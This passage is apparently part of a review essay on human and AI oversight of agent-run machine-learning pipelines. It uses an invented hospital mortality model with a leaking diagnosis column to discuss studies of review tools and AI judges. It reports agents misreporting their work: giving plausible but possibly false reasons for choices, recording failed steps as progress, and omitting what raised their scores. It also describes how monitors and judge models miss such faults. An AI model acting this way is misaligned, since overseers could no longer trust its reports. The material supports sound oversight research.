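Liu and colleagues conclude that guidance at a few important decisions works better than either full autonomy or approval of every step. This fits the rule for placing stops, under which a stop that finds nothing wastes effort. But the team scripted the interventions in advance instead of using live reviewers, so a tired or careless reviewer can't explain the poor result for Step-by-Step.

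That result is hard to explain in any other way. Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's stages, and the team reports giving every mode the same guidance at the stages it covers. Step-by-Step should therefore have received everything CoPilot did at those stages, plus approvals at the other 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that the approvals added noise, but it's strange that the word "approved" would lower a paper's score by two points. CoPilot could also pause when the system was uncertain, which may have brought in extra guidance. The number of interventions is unclear, since the results table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. With 19 interventions, CoPilot would not be a light form of oversight.

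Luck may account for some of the differences, because each mode ran only once per topic. In a separate test, the team ran Full-Auto three times per topic and kept the best paper, which raised the mean score from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than any guided mode except CoPilot. Choosing the highest of three scores is bound to inflate the average, and only three of the ten papers were accepted. Still, if repeating the same mode can raise the average this much, a one-point gap between two modes is weak evidence that one is better.

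The scores appear to come from the pipeline's own quality gate, which is one of the stages where CoPilot receives guidance. A second evaluation avoids this problem by using two AI judges, which assessed the code, runs and analysis on 25 topics against a detailed rubric. They scored CoPilot at 0.648, Full-Auto at 0.596, and AI Scientist v2, a competing system that used the same language model, at 0.419. Guidance added about 0.05, less than a third of the 0.18 that Full-Auto's better system design added over AI Scientist v2. More than half of CoPilot's advantage under the quality gate's scoring might therefore be specific to that gate, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

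The content of the guidance probably mattered more than its frequency. For one topic, the agents compared forms of cross-validation, a way to test models by repeatedly splitting the same data. Without guidance, all eight methods produced identical results, with an estimated bias of exactly zero. An automatic check flagged this, but the run continued. The system's filter against invented numbers also passed the paper, because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the agents were given scripted instructions to confirm that the methods gave different results, check that the slowest one fitted the time limit, and claim only what the logs supported. The score rose from 4.0 to 8.0. The author of a script can target a known weakness, whereas a live reviewer must first find it.

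Early and late guidance helped in different ways. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60. Late guidance made the papers' claims match their results, but it couldn't supply measurements that were never taken. The hospital could have the same problem if the data agent drops the site column at the beginning and a reviewer asks for results from each site at the end.

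AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause function can also learn where to pause for human review. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule the system, and lets the run continue at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. If a doctor approved feature lists without reading them, SmartPause would learn to stop showing them to her.

### How much detail the comments need

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) kept the timing of the feedback fixed and varied the comments. In each of the benchmark's 102 tasks, an agent has to write code that implements a method from a published paper. The agent receives feedback at one of five levels after each attempt, and has ten rounds to pass all the tests. The examples in the table are invented for the hospital, and the last three columns give the percentage of tasks each model solved.

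| Level | What the agent learns | Example | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code failed, and where the log is | "Two tests failed" | 29.4 | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| 1 | A short description of the error | "The same patients are in both parts" | 45.1 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | The cause | "The code splits admissions instead of patients" | 55.9 | 43.1 | 33.3 |
| 3 | How to correct it, in words | "Assign each patient, with all their stays, to one part" | 63.7 | 49.0 | 33.3 |
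| 4 | The correct code | A working function | 71.6 | 70.6 | 48.0 |

GPT-5's largest single gain came from the short description at level 1, while DeepSeek gained most from the finished code. Claude Sonnet 4 solved no more tasks when told how to correct an error than when it knew only the cause. All three models are from 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the differences suggest that the value of a comment depends on the agent as well as the reviewer.

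The feedback in these runs came from a language model, o4-mini, rather than a person. It had access to the test results and the correct code, with notes explaining the code. In a smaller test, Miao and colleagues collected 50 samples of feedback from human annotators. These also helped GPT-5, but less than the simulated feedback did at every level. The team describes the human comments as partial and noisy, often pointing out only surface problems. The main results therefore show what an agent can do with feedback based on a correct solution, and no one at the hospital has a correct mortality model to compare with the agents' version.

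More rounds can partly replace better comments. With 15 rounds instead of ten, GPT-5 solved 54.9% of the tasks at level 0, almost as many as it solved in ten rounds when told the causes of its errors. The extra rounds helped because failing tests kept showing the agent that something was wrong. A mortality model that uses *dx_3* passes its tests, so extra rounds would give the agents no reason to remove the column. In that case, even a level 1 comment has to come from someone who knows about the column.

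Agents also ignore comments or act on them badly. According to the team's automated classification, GPT-5 fully fixed the error after 51% of level 1 comments and 66% of level 3 comments. In the earlier calculation, a stop broke even if the doctor found 14.5% of the faults and the agents fixed every one she found. If they fixed only half, she would have to find 29%.

### Work that the experts rejected

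In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what agents produce without human guidance. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One of the papers concerned TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for language model use, additional computing credits and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

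The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The researchers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence. The agent started with hypotheses close to the researchers' own, but rejected them after tests on small hand-built or synthetic datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. The researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell that such tests settled very little.

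The agent had already received many of these criticisms from other AI systems, which Kirgis and colleagues had told it to use as reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, its own review process never recommended acceptance. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its findings. It had given up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and it finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. The researchers mainly contributed a judgement about how serious the problems were. They thought the faults meant that the research needed a new design, while the agent treated them as matters for the limitations section.

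The same response could happen at the hospital. A doctor might correctly point out that staff fill in *dx_3* at discharge, and the agent might add a note that "some diagnosis codes may be recorded late" but keep the column. To prevent this, the doctor needs the power to block training until the column is removed, and someone has to check the new feature list instead of relying on the agent's reply.

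The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first system's design doesn't seem to be the cause. Stronger models have come out since. Nobody guided the agent during the run, so the study shows where expert judgement was missing but not whether a few comments from the authors would have rescued the papers.

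### Who gives the feedback

The people in these studies knew a lot about the work. Researchers guided *Agent Laboratory*, and PhD-level researchers with publications at leading conferences built the tasks in *RECODE-H*. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had already answered the research questions themselves. But AutoML-Agent is meant for non-experts, and these results may not hold for them. They might be able to start a run and approve each step without knowing whether the steps are sound.

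Even for researchers, a system that was easy to use did not necessarily produce good work. Those who guided *Agent Laboratory* gave it 4.0 out of 5 for how easy it was to build a project, its highest rating on the four questions about the experience of using it, but they gave the resulting papers 4.13 out of 10. They found the system easier to use on the listed topics but more useful on topics they chose themselves. A hospital that asked its staff only whether the pipeline was easy to use would learn very little about the quality of the mortality model.

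People may also judge their own projects differently from outside reviewers. The researchers scored papers on topics they had chosen slightly higher than papers on listed topics (4.25 against 4.0), while outside reviewers scored the papers on listed topics higher (4.5 against 4.25). With so few ratings, a single reviewer could have produced either difference. But the possibility matters for the hospital, because the person who requested the mortality model and hopes to use it is often also the person asked to approve it.

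Someone who can judge one part of the pipeline may still miss a fault in another. A doctor who objects to *dx_3* may not know that the split needs checking, while a data scientist would probably ask about it at once but might accept *dx_3* as an ordinary diagnosis. Either could go through every stage of the run and still approve a model with a fault that the other would have caught.

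## What must be explained to the person who decides?

The data scientist might have questioned *dx_3* if the screen had shown when staff fill it in, and the doctor might have questioned the split if the screen had shown that the same patient was in both parts. To judge the column and the split, they need a process explanation, which describes what the agents did and why they built the model as they did. A standard model explanation describes why the trained mortality model gives a particular prediction, so it would have shown them neither fact.

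Process explanations also have to start earlier than model explanations. Rahman and colleagues place interpretation and explanation after model building in their six-stage scheme of a data-science project. That order suits model explanations, which need a finished model. But a reviewer may be unable to recover the reasons for rejecting a plan unless the system saves them at the time.

### What a feature-importance chart reveals

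SHAP, a widely used method of model explanation, splits a prediction into contributions from each feature. It starts with the model's average prediction, adds the patient's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the predicted risk. These changes depend on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages them over the possible orders.

Suppose a model uses only age and *dx_3*, and its average predicted risk is 2%. For one patient, the model would predict 3% from age alone, 30% from *dx_3* alone and 33% from both.

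| Order | Points added by age | Points added by *dx_3* |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then *dx_3* | 1 | 30 |
| *dx_3*, then age | 3 | 28 |
| Average | 2 | 29 |

The two averages add up to 31 points, the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk. A feature-importance chart repeats the calculation for many patients and ranks the features by the average size of their contributions. In the hospital's model, *dx_3* would probably have by far the longest bar. A doctor who would never read through 212 features might ask about the top one, and the coding staff could then tell her that they assign it at discharge.

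The chart shows how heavily the model relies on *dx_3*, but not when someone fills it in. The longest bar can also belong to a legitimate feature, such as the oxygen level on arrival. A leak can be easy to miss if the agents turn the discharge codes into 40 separate columns, because each may have a short bar. A doctor who checks only whether the ranking makes medical sense may find a leak reassuring, because a code for cardiac arrest should predict death.

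The chart omits much of what the agents did, including that the manager rejected logistic regression without running it and that the data agent merged two sites with implausibly low mortality. A model trained on a careless split could have almost the same chart as one trained on a sound split.

### A black box that builds another

Users complained about this gap before agents ran the pipeline. In *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work. Two described it as a "double black-box" because automation added another opaque layer to machine learning, which was already opaque. Most platforms explained the outcome, for example through feature importance, but didn't clearly explain how the search had found the model. Sun and colleagues suggest that vendors may regard their methods as trade secrets or think that ordinary users don't need to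 know.

The interviewees worked around the problem. One checked whether the learning curves, which show how performance changes during training, made sense. Another, whose company scored credit applications, compared AutoML's results with the previous model's and treated a large difference as a possible fault. The hospital could likewise compare its model with an older risk score. A leaking model would differ sharply from the older score on past records, so staff would have a reason to investigate but wouldn't know the cause.

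*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) had similarly described AutoML as a black box that creates another. Its tool shows which pipelines a search tried and how the search chose their settings, and it explains individual models. The paper also describes a simpler measure of a feature's importance than SHAP, namely how much the model's accuracy falls when that feature's values are shuffled.

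In a hypothetical example of the tool's use, a physician wants to predict cardiovascular disease. The best-scoring model relies heavily on the patient's sex. She objects to this and chooses the next model, which uses chest pain during exercise instead. The example also shows the weakness of judging a model by whether its features seem sensible. Sex is an established risk factor for heart disease, so she may have rejected the better model, and she would probably have accepted a model that used a diagnosis code recorded after the prediction.

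Zöller and colleagues also asked 36 domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers to rank 24 kinds of information by their importance for trust. Nearly everyone put the model's performance first. Domain experts cared significantly more than the other groups about the meanings of the columns. Data scientists said they would always explore the data themselves before using AutoML. When agents do that exploration, a data scientist needs the column meanings as much as a doctor does. The ranking measured what people thought would earn their trust, which may not help them find a fault, since *dx_3* makes their top choice, the final score, misleading.

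### A record of one decision

Language-model agents leave a record of much of their process in plans, messages and code, but the record can be too long to read. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) examines a team of agents that exchanged 71 messages to answer a single question about baseball statistics, producing a log of 6,368 words and a wrong answer. A run that builds a mortality model could easily produce more text, so a doctor with ten minutes needs a short record of the decisions she can judge.

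A usable decision record contains the choice, the alternatives, the evidence the agent saw, the provenance of the data, the predicted and measured effects, and what would reverse the choice. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, recommend several of these elements. They suggest that an agent should consult the user before a high-impact decision and explain why it proposes the action, which data it would affect and how it might influence later results. The hospital's record for *dx_3* might look like this, with invented details:

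| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Keep *dx_3* as one of 212 features |
| Alternatives | Drop it (tested); keep only diagnoses present on arrival (not tested, because no column marks them) |
| Evidence seen | Column name, 500 sample rows, share of missing values, association with death; no description of the field |
| Provenance | Copied unchanged from the admissions table; time of entry unknown |
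| Predicted effect | Validation AUPRC rises by 0.02 |
| Measured effect | Validation AUPRC is 0.29 with the column and 0.17 without it |
| What would reverse the choice | Evidence that staff fill in the column after admission |

The last entry turns a technical decision into a question for the coding staff. The words "time of entry unknown" are just as important, because if the agent had written "diagnosis on arrival", it would have replaced a visible gap with a guess, and the doctor would have had no reason to ask. The actual gain was also six times what the agent expected, which is a reason to look more closely even though the score improved.

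Once the coding staff have answered, the hospital should save the answer where later runs can use it. Van Clief and McDermott keep reference files, which stay the same from run to run, separate from the files that a single run produces. If the reference files noted that staff assign *dx_3* at discharge, the doctor would not face the same question at next month's retraining.

A full record for each of the 212 features would be nearly as hard to review as the log. The hospital could reserve full records for decisions about which patients to include, how to split them and which metric to use, and for any column with an unknown time of entry or an unusually large effect. A plain list would do for the other features.

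### Searching a log for the cause of a failure

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from that point. They tested it with 14 people at Microsoft. Six looked for errors in failed runs, using AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets for another. They described the errors equally well with both, although five preferred the full version. The other eight spent 30 minutes trying to steer a failed run to the right answer. Two succeeded, but the group rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5, so people can value a tool highly without solving the problem it was built for.

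More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific. People who knew how the agents worked internally found them easier to steer, which is a drawback for a doctor without that knowledge.

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, summarised the run in layers. A developer sees the overall plan, opens one action within it, and then reads the log of a single operation. Twelve developers each examined one failed run with DiLLS and another with plain logs. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with plain logs. The study had no answer key, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms.

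Agreement between developers offers some reassurance. Three developers examined each case in each condition. All three reported 58% of the failures found with DiLLS, and 20% of those found with plain logs. But the three using DiLLS read the same summary, so a mistake in it could have misled them all.

Participants in both studies knew that the agents had given a wrong answer. A doctor reviewing a mortality model with an excellent score has no such warning, so she may never look for an error.

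### How MUSE presents a run

MUSE is meant to show users where to look. Chen and colleagues first watched seven people do data-science tasks with an autonomous agent system and an AI coding assistant. The participants wanted to follow the work as a series of recognisable steps, see quickly which ones needed review, attach a correction to a particular step, and intervene while the agents were running. Three relied on the tool and skipped some intermediate results unless an output looked wrong.

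MUSE runs alongside a data-science agent and records its reasoning text, tool calls, code, status signals and intermediate results. The agent emits a marker whenever it finishes a stage, and MUSE uses these markers to divide the log into stages. A language model then describes each stage at five levels of detail. The hospital examples below are invented.

| Level | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
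| L1 | The title of the stage | Feature engineering |
| L2 | A short summary | Prepared 212 features for the model |
| L3 | The sub-steps in order | Fill missing values, encode diagnoses, count earlier stays |
| L4 | Files, commands and settings | Encode *dx_1* to *dx_5* as categories |
| L5 | The original code and outputs | The line of code that reads *dx_3* |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the system with a sales manager who has little programming experience and stays mostly at L2. A doctor who did the same would not see *dx_3*, which first appears at L4 in the hospital example. The levels make the log easier to navigate, but the doctor still needs a reason to open the right stage.

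The warnings are meant to provide that reason. A language model checks each stage against 20 rules, which cover faults such as deleting too many rows, joining tables in a way that duplicates records, or claiming success without checking the output. None of the rules specifically covers prediction-time leakage. One covers violations of the task specification, and it might catch *dx_3* if the specification still included "predict at admission". But applying the rule would also require knowing when staff fill in the column, and that information isn't in the code.

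The user can ask for a verification plan when a result looks doubtful. MUSE proposes three to five checks and, if necessary, writes a script for the chosen one without changing the pipeline's own files. The sales manager asks it to recompute a model's R² (a measure of how closely predictions match the actual values) and feels reassured when MUSE confirms the figure. This check can catch an invented or miscalculated score, but the hospital's AUPRC of 0.29 would also pass it with *dx_3* still in the model. Retraining without that column would be much more informative, but someone would first have to suspect the column.

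A user can also repair a step in place. In the sales example, the agent deletes every row with a missing value. MUSE warns of this, links to the line of code and offers three repairs. The manager chooses to keep rows with a partial history. MUSE turns this choice into an instruction, and the data-science agent redoes that step and everything after it. The new results overwrite any later results that the repair made invalid, so a hospital that wants to keep the measured effect of the rejected version in its decision record would have to save a copy before the repair.

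### Faster and more confident users

Chen and colleagues tested MUSE with 15 people from fields such as finance, physics and education. Five worked with raw logs, five with layered summaries modelled on DiLLS, and five with MUSE. The DiLLS group received warnings from the same detection method as the MUSE group but had to make repairs elsewhere. Each person did two tasks, such as forecasting sales or identifying customers likely to leave, and had 30 minutes for each. The agents used either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Opus 4.6.

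A task counted as correct if the participant produced a working pipeline in time and the experimenters found no mistake in its data preparation, features, choice of model, training or evaluation.

| | Raw logs | DiLLS-style summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Correct tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Warnings resolved per person | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

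MUSE users took 35% less time than the raw-log group and 9% less than the DiLLS group. Only the first difference was statistically significant. The results favour organised summaries over raw logs, but they don't show that MUSE produces more correct pipelines than DiLLS-style summaries.

All seven failed tasks were recorded at the 30-minute limit, so participants seem to have failed mainly because they ran out of time. Nobody finished early with a pipeline that the experimenters rejected. The test is therefore better evidence of how quickly people can get a pipeline working than of whether they notice a hidden fault.

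Users' confidence didn't match how many tasks they got right. MUSE users rated their confidence in the results at 5.80 out of 7. The other two groups averaged 4.20 and 2.60, but the paper doesn't label which is which. If the averages are in the same order as the conditions, people with raw logs were more confident than the DiLLS group, although they got far fewer tasks right. MUSE users also agreed much more strongly than the DiLLS group that the system helped them trust its outputs, yet both groups got nine tasks right. The MUSE group used the verification function only five times in ten tasks, so most of that trust can't have come from checking results.

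A convenient repair button evidently makes people more likely to act on a warning. But the warnings that MUSE users resolved aren't evidence that they found more errors, because the system had already found those problems. The study included no planted faults, so it didn't test whether users would notice a fault without a warning. Adding a column like *dx_3* to every participant's data and counting who removed it would test this more directly.

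More than half of the warnings (56%) concerned code that assumed certain columns existed without checking. Users were most likely to act on warnings about evaluation, such as a warning that a model had been tested on only one split, and asked for seven revisions in response to them. Chen and colleagues had told their own data-science agent to use a single split, so users were partly correcting the system's design. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question. *dx_3* belongs in this group, where the fix depends on knowledge that neither MUSE nor most of its users would have.

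### When an agent gives its reasons

Suppose the doctor asks why *dx_3* is in the model, and the agent replies that diagnoses reflect how ill a patient is. That makes medical sense, but the agent may have kept the column only because it raised the validation score. A language model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, so the explanation may not describe the computation behind the earlier choice. In a team of agents, the explanation may come from an agent that didn't make the choice and has seen only a summary of it.

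Agents' accounts of their own progress can also be wrong. DiLLS gets some of its information by asking agents to evaluate themselves. One participant in the study by Sheng and colleagues saw a system change its plan, find the same article as before and again fail to extract the information. The system still recorded this as progress, and the agents seemed to have ignored what they had learned under the earlier plan. This is a single observation, but it shows how a summary can pass on a mistaken self-assessment.

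In the shortcut experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the agents gave no hint of the fault in about 40% of the runs that both judges considered invalid. This is broader evidence that agents' accounts often leave out what made the score rise, but it doesn't show how often agents give a false reason for a choice.

MUSE has a warning for agents whose actions don't match their stated plan. It could catch an agent that says it will split the data by patient but writes code that splits by admission. If an agent describes its action accurately but gives a false reason for it, the warning can't catch that.

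An analyst can test a stated reason by changing the supposed cause of the choice and rerunning the agent, as AGDebugger allows. She could return to the point just before the agent chose the columns, remove the validation scores from its messages and let it choose again. If the agent keeps *dx_3* in nine of ten runs with the scores but in only two of ten without them, the scores influenced the choice, whatever reason the agent gives. She needs several runs of each version because a language model may respond differently each time, as Epperson and colleagues point out.

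The hospital can check much of the decision record without trusting the agent. The saved model's list of inputs shows whether it uses *dx_3*, and the code shows which table the column came from. The hospital can learn when the value appears from the record system's timestamps or the coding staff. Retraining with and without the column reproduces the measured effect. The log shows whether the agents ran an alternative or only mentioned it, and which files they opened, although opening a file doesn't prove that its contents affected the choice. A predicted effect is credible only if the system saved it before the measurement. All these checks require logs that the agents can't edit.

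The agent's reason for preferring one option is much harder to confirm, so the doctor should treat it as a suggestion about what to check. She can act without confirming it. Once the coding staff confirm that they assign *dx_3* at discharge, the hospital can remove the column, however convincing the agent's reason for keeping it sounds.

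## Can another AI system check the agents' decisions first?

A run that builds a mortality model may involve hundreds of decisions, and the coding staff can't answer questions about all of them. Another AI system could review the decisions first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026) propose such a system, the Evaluation Agent, in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*. It reads the dataset and the agents' decision logs, code and models, and scores each decision without taking part in the run.

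### What 23 systems left unmeasured

Du and colleagues reviewed 23 agent-based AutoML systems, including AutoML-Agent and MLZero. All 23 measured success by performance on the final task, and none reported a measure of whether individual decisions were sound. Twenty had intermediate checks, but for other purposes. AutoML-Agent's checks, for example, only show whether a requirement was met. I-MCTS has a language model score possible steps out of 100, but uses the scores to steer its search towards better final performance. Such a score would favour the column *dx_3*, because it raises AUPRC.

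None of the 23 tested whether the finished model could handle noisy or shifted data, and none set out to measure how a different decision would have changed the result. The team found the papers by keyword search and doesn't claim to have covered everything, so the zeros show that such measures are rare but don't rule out their use elsewhere. The review did not include MUSE, which does check each stage of a run.

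### Four components and five scores

The Evaluation Agent's Decision Assessor is a language model designed to score each decision out of 100 and explain the score. The score is based on five dimensions, shown here with invented examples from the hospital.

| Dimension | What the assessor asks | A decision that should score badly |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Does the choice suit the data and the task? | Training a huge neural network on 200 deaths |
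| Consistency | Does it fit the earlier decisions? | Tuning for AUROC after the hospital chose AUPRC |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything relevant? | Repairing missing blood tests but not missing ages |
| Efficiency | Is the computing cost reasonable? | Tuning a 12-feature logistic regression for a week |
| Risk | Could it cause leakage or overfitting? | Using *dx_3* to predict at admission |

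The assessor also links each decision to the earlier ones it depends on, so that an analyst can trace a bad result back through them. A Reasoning Validator compares the agents' stated reasons with the data and the logs. It looks for contradictions, recalculates claimed figures and checks that the agents followed their stated plans. A Model Quality Assessor tests the finished model's performance, robustness, fairness, calibration and speed.

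The last component, the Counterfactual Analyzer, compares a choice with its alternatives. It picks a decision that seems uncertain or influential, substitutes two to four plausible alternatives, and reruns only the steps that the change affects. The effect of an alternative is

$$\Delta = \text{metric}(a') - \text{metric}(a)$$

where *a* is the agent's choice and *a′* the alternative. When a higher metric is better, a positive Δ means that the alternative would have done better. For the hospital, keeping *dx_3* gives an AUPRC of 0.29 and dropping it gives 0.17, so Δ is −0.12 and the comparison favours the leak. The method measures how much a decision affects the score, but it can't tell whether the score deserves trust.

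### What the four experiments tested

In the first experiment, Du and colleagues took 25 decisions from the agent AIDE's work on each of five public tables, which covered credit risk, income, survival on the *Titanic*, diabetes and house prices. They planted faults in 15 of each 25, such as shuffling a time series at random or using the target to build a feature. The Evaluation Agent flagged 68 of the 75 faulty decisions and 5 of the 50 sound ones. Its precision was therefore 68/73, or 0.932, and its recall 68/75, or 0.907. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

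$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.919$$

Flagging all 125 decisions would have given an F1 of 0.75, because 60% of them were faulty. Faults are presumably much rarer in real runs. If 50 of 1,000 decisions were faulty, the same detection rates would produce about 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, and F1 would fall to 0.48.

A more serious limitation is that no language model judged these decisions. The team's test version used fixed rules and added random noise to the scores. The Decision Assessor's part took 0.12 milliseconds, far too little for a language model call. Over 500 repetitions with different noise, the average F1 was 0.895, and only 14.4% of them reached 0.919. The descriptions of the seven missed faults contained no explicit warning sign. The experiment therefore shows that rules can recognise planted faults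 when the log describes them in suspicious terms, but an entry such as "keep *dx_3* as one of 212 features" contains no such terms.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a benchmark that mixes the two. A simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted faults but worse on the failures that agents had produced themselves.

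The second experiment used 60 short pieces of reasoning, 12 in each category, which two people had labelled. The table shows how many each method got right in each category.

| Category | Evaluation Agent | Keyword rules | Plain language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reasoning | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Invented fact | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Contradiction | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong number | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Action doesn't match the reasoning | 6 | 0 | 1 |
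| Total out of 60 | 45 | 17 | 16 |

The Evaluation Agent's 75% (45 of 60) is hard to interpret. If a method only had to call each piece valid or invalid, calling all 60 invalid would have scored higher, with 48 correct. If it also had to name the type of error, 45 is a good result. Here too the Evaluation Agent ran as a fixed program, so its lead comes from better rules and access to the logs, not from a better language model. It caught only half of the mismatches between action and reasoning.

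In the third experiment, the team assessed models built by AutoGluon, an AutoML tool without agents. The *Titanic* model was 96.9% accurate, but its predicted probabilities were off by 28.8 percentage points on average, and its predicted survival rates for men and women differed by 46 points. The house-price model's error grew almost fivefold when 30% of the values were missing. Such tests reveal problems that an accuracy score doesn't show, but someone has to interpret the results. Women on the *Titanic* did survive much more often than men, so the gap isn't a fault in itself. Similarly, a mortality model should predict more deaths among older patients.

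The accuracy is more suspicious than the gap. The experiment had data on 1,309 passengers, the same number as a widely used file that records which lifeboat each survivor boarded. Models without that column usually score well below 90%. If the *Titanic* model used it, information about who survived leaked into the inputs, and the quality report presented an inflated score as strong performance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test leak detection at this stage.

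In the fourth experiment, 45 alternative decisions changed the final metric by between −4.9% and +8.3%, with an average of 1.6%. Choosing a different model had the largest average effect (2.7%), followed by changing the features (1.5%) and the data preparation (0.7%). Over 500 repetitions, the ranking stayed the same, but the averages rose to 3.56%, 2.75% and 2.35%. The team attributes the variation between repetitions to simulated performance, so these figures may not come from retrained models. They are more useful for illustrating the method than for measuring how much real decisions matter.

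All four experiments used tabular data, so they can't show how the method would handle an X-ray or a nurse's note. The design also names Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, which are now old models, but this matters less because the tests didn't use them as judges.

The Evaluation Agent also examined only completed runs, so the hospital would learn of a fault after training and perhaps after the final test. A developer could instead run it after each decision and pause the pipeline when a score is low. Du and colleagues estimate that 70 evaluations with real language-model calls would take 35 to 140 seconds, which is fast enough for this use.

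### Would a different model make different mistakes?

Having one language model judge another can be circular. If both learned from similar texts that diagnosis codes are ordinary features, the judge may accept *dx_3* for the same reason the agent chose it. Du and colleagues' design therefore uses different model families, Claude for the agent and GPT-4 for the validator, and adds fixed rules. They expect this to reduce shared errors but not eliminate them. Their experiments can't confirm this because the validator ran without GPT-4.

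*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports using a judge from a different model family. It found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. But the most accurate models also shared more errors with each other, so the benefit of using a different family may shrink as models improve.

A standard formula shows what shared errors cost. If *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

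$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors are perfectly correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The dependence was stronger among the leading models, even those from different providers.

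Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were correlated. Using one type after the other brought only small gains. None of these studies concerned decisions in a machine-learning pipeline, and they measured errors shared between judges, not between a judge and the agent it checks. They still give the hospital good reason not to treat a second provider's approval as independent confirmation.

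Fixed rules have better evidence behind them. In the August test, LeakBench's verifier eliminated the leaks using a record of when each column becomes available. A language-model judge with the same record might do as well. A judge that reads only the agents' log lacks the same fact the agents lack, whoever built it. The hospital would probably gain more from giving the verifier the coding staff's description of *dx_3* than from buying a different model.

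### What rules and language-model judges can catch

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys "workflow harnesses", the control structures around data agents that are meant to prevent silent failures. It distinguishes checks against explicit conditions from methods that grade each step. For example, some systems that write database queries discard candidates whose outputs break consistency rules. Another system, TabTracer, inspects the table after every action and scores its new state.

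The table applies the distinction to the hospital.

| Fault | Fixed rule | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is in both the training and the test data | Catches it by comparing identifiers | May notice it if the code shows a split by admission |
| *dx_3* is used at admission | Catches it only if someone recorded the time of entry | May ask about it, but can't work out the time from the name |
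| The stated reason doesn't match the code | Misses most cases | Can compare the two, but may accept a plausible account |
| The metric doesn't suit the ward | Can't judge it | Can question it, but doesn't know how many beds the ward has |
| A fault nobody anticipated | Misses it | May notice it |

A rule gives the same verdict every time, and an analyst can inspect the reason for it. A language model's verdict may vary between runs, and good writing may sway it, which may be why automated reviewers overrated the agents' papers. It therefore makes sense to use a rule wherever the hospital can state the condition exactly, and the language-model judge for the rest. Zhou and colleagues point out that documents and images offer few explicit conditions, so checks on them depend more on judgements of meaning. For example, a feature taken from the nurse's admission note would be harder to verify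 than a column in the admissions table.

They also describe a problem that affects both kinds of check. An agent may be unsure what a column means, but the later steps receive only its best guess and treat that guess as a fact. A verifier that can answer only "pass" or "fail" makes this worse, so it should also be able to answer "unknown" and send *dx_3* to the coding staff if nobody has recorded when it was entered. According to Zhou and colleagues, the field also lacks a large shared collection of real failures and repairs, which helps explain why Du and colleagues had to plant their own faults.

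### Finding the agent and the step

Once the hospital knows that a run has failed, an automatic method can try to find the cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the benchmark Who&When from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes for each, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

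The best methods using GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Random guessing would find the right step in about 12%. Showing the model the whole log worked best for finding the agent, while going through it one step at a time worked best for finding the step. In logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero.

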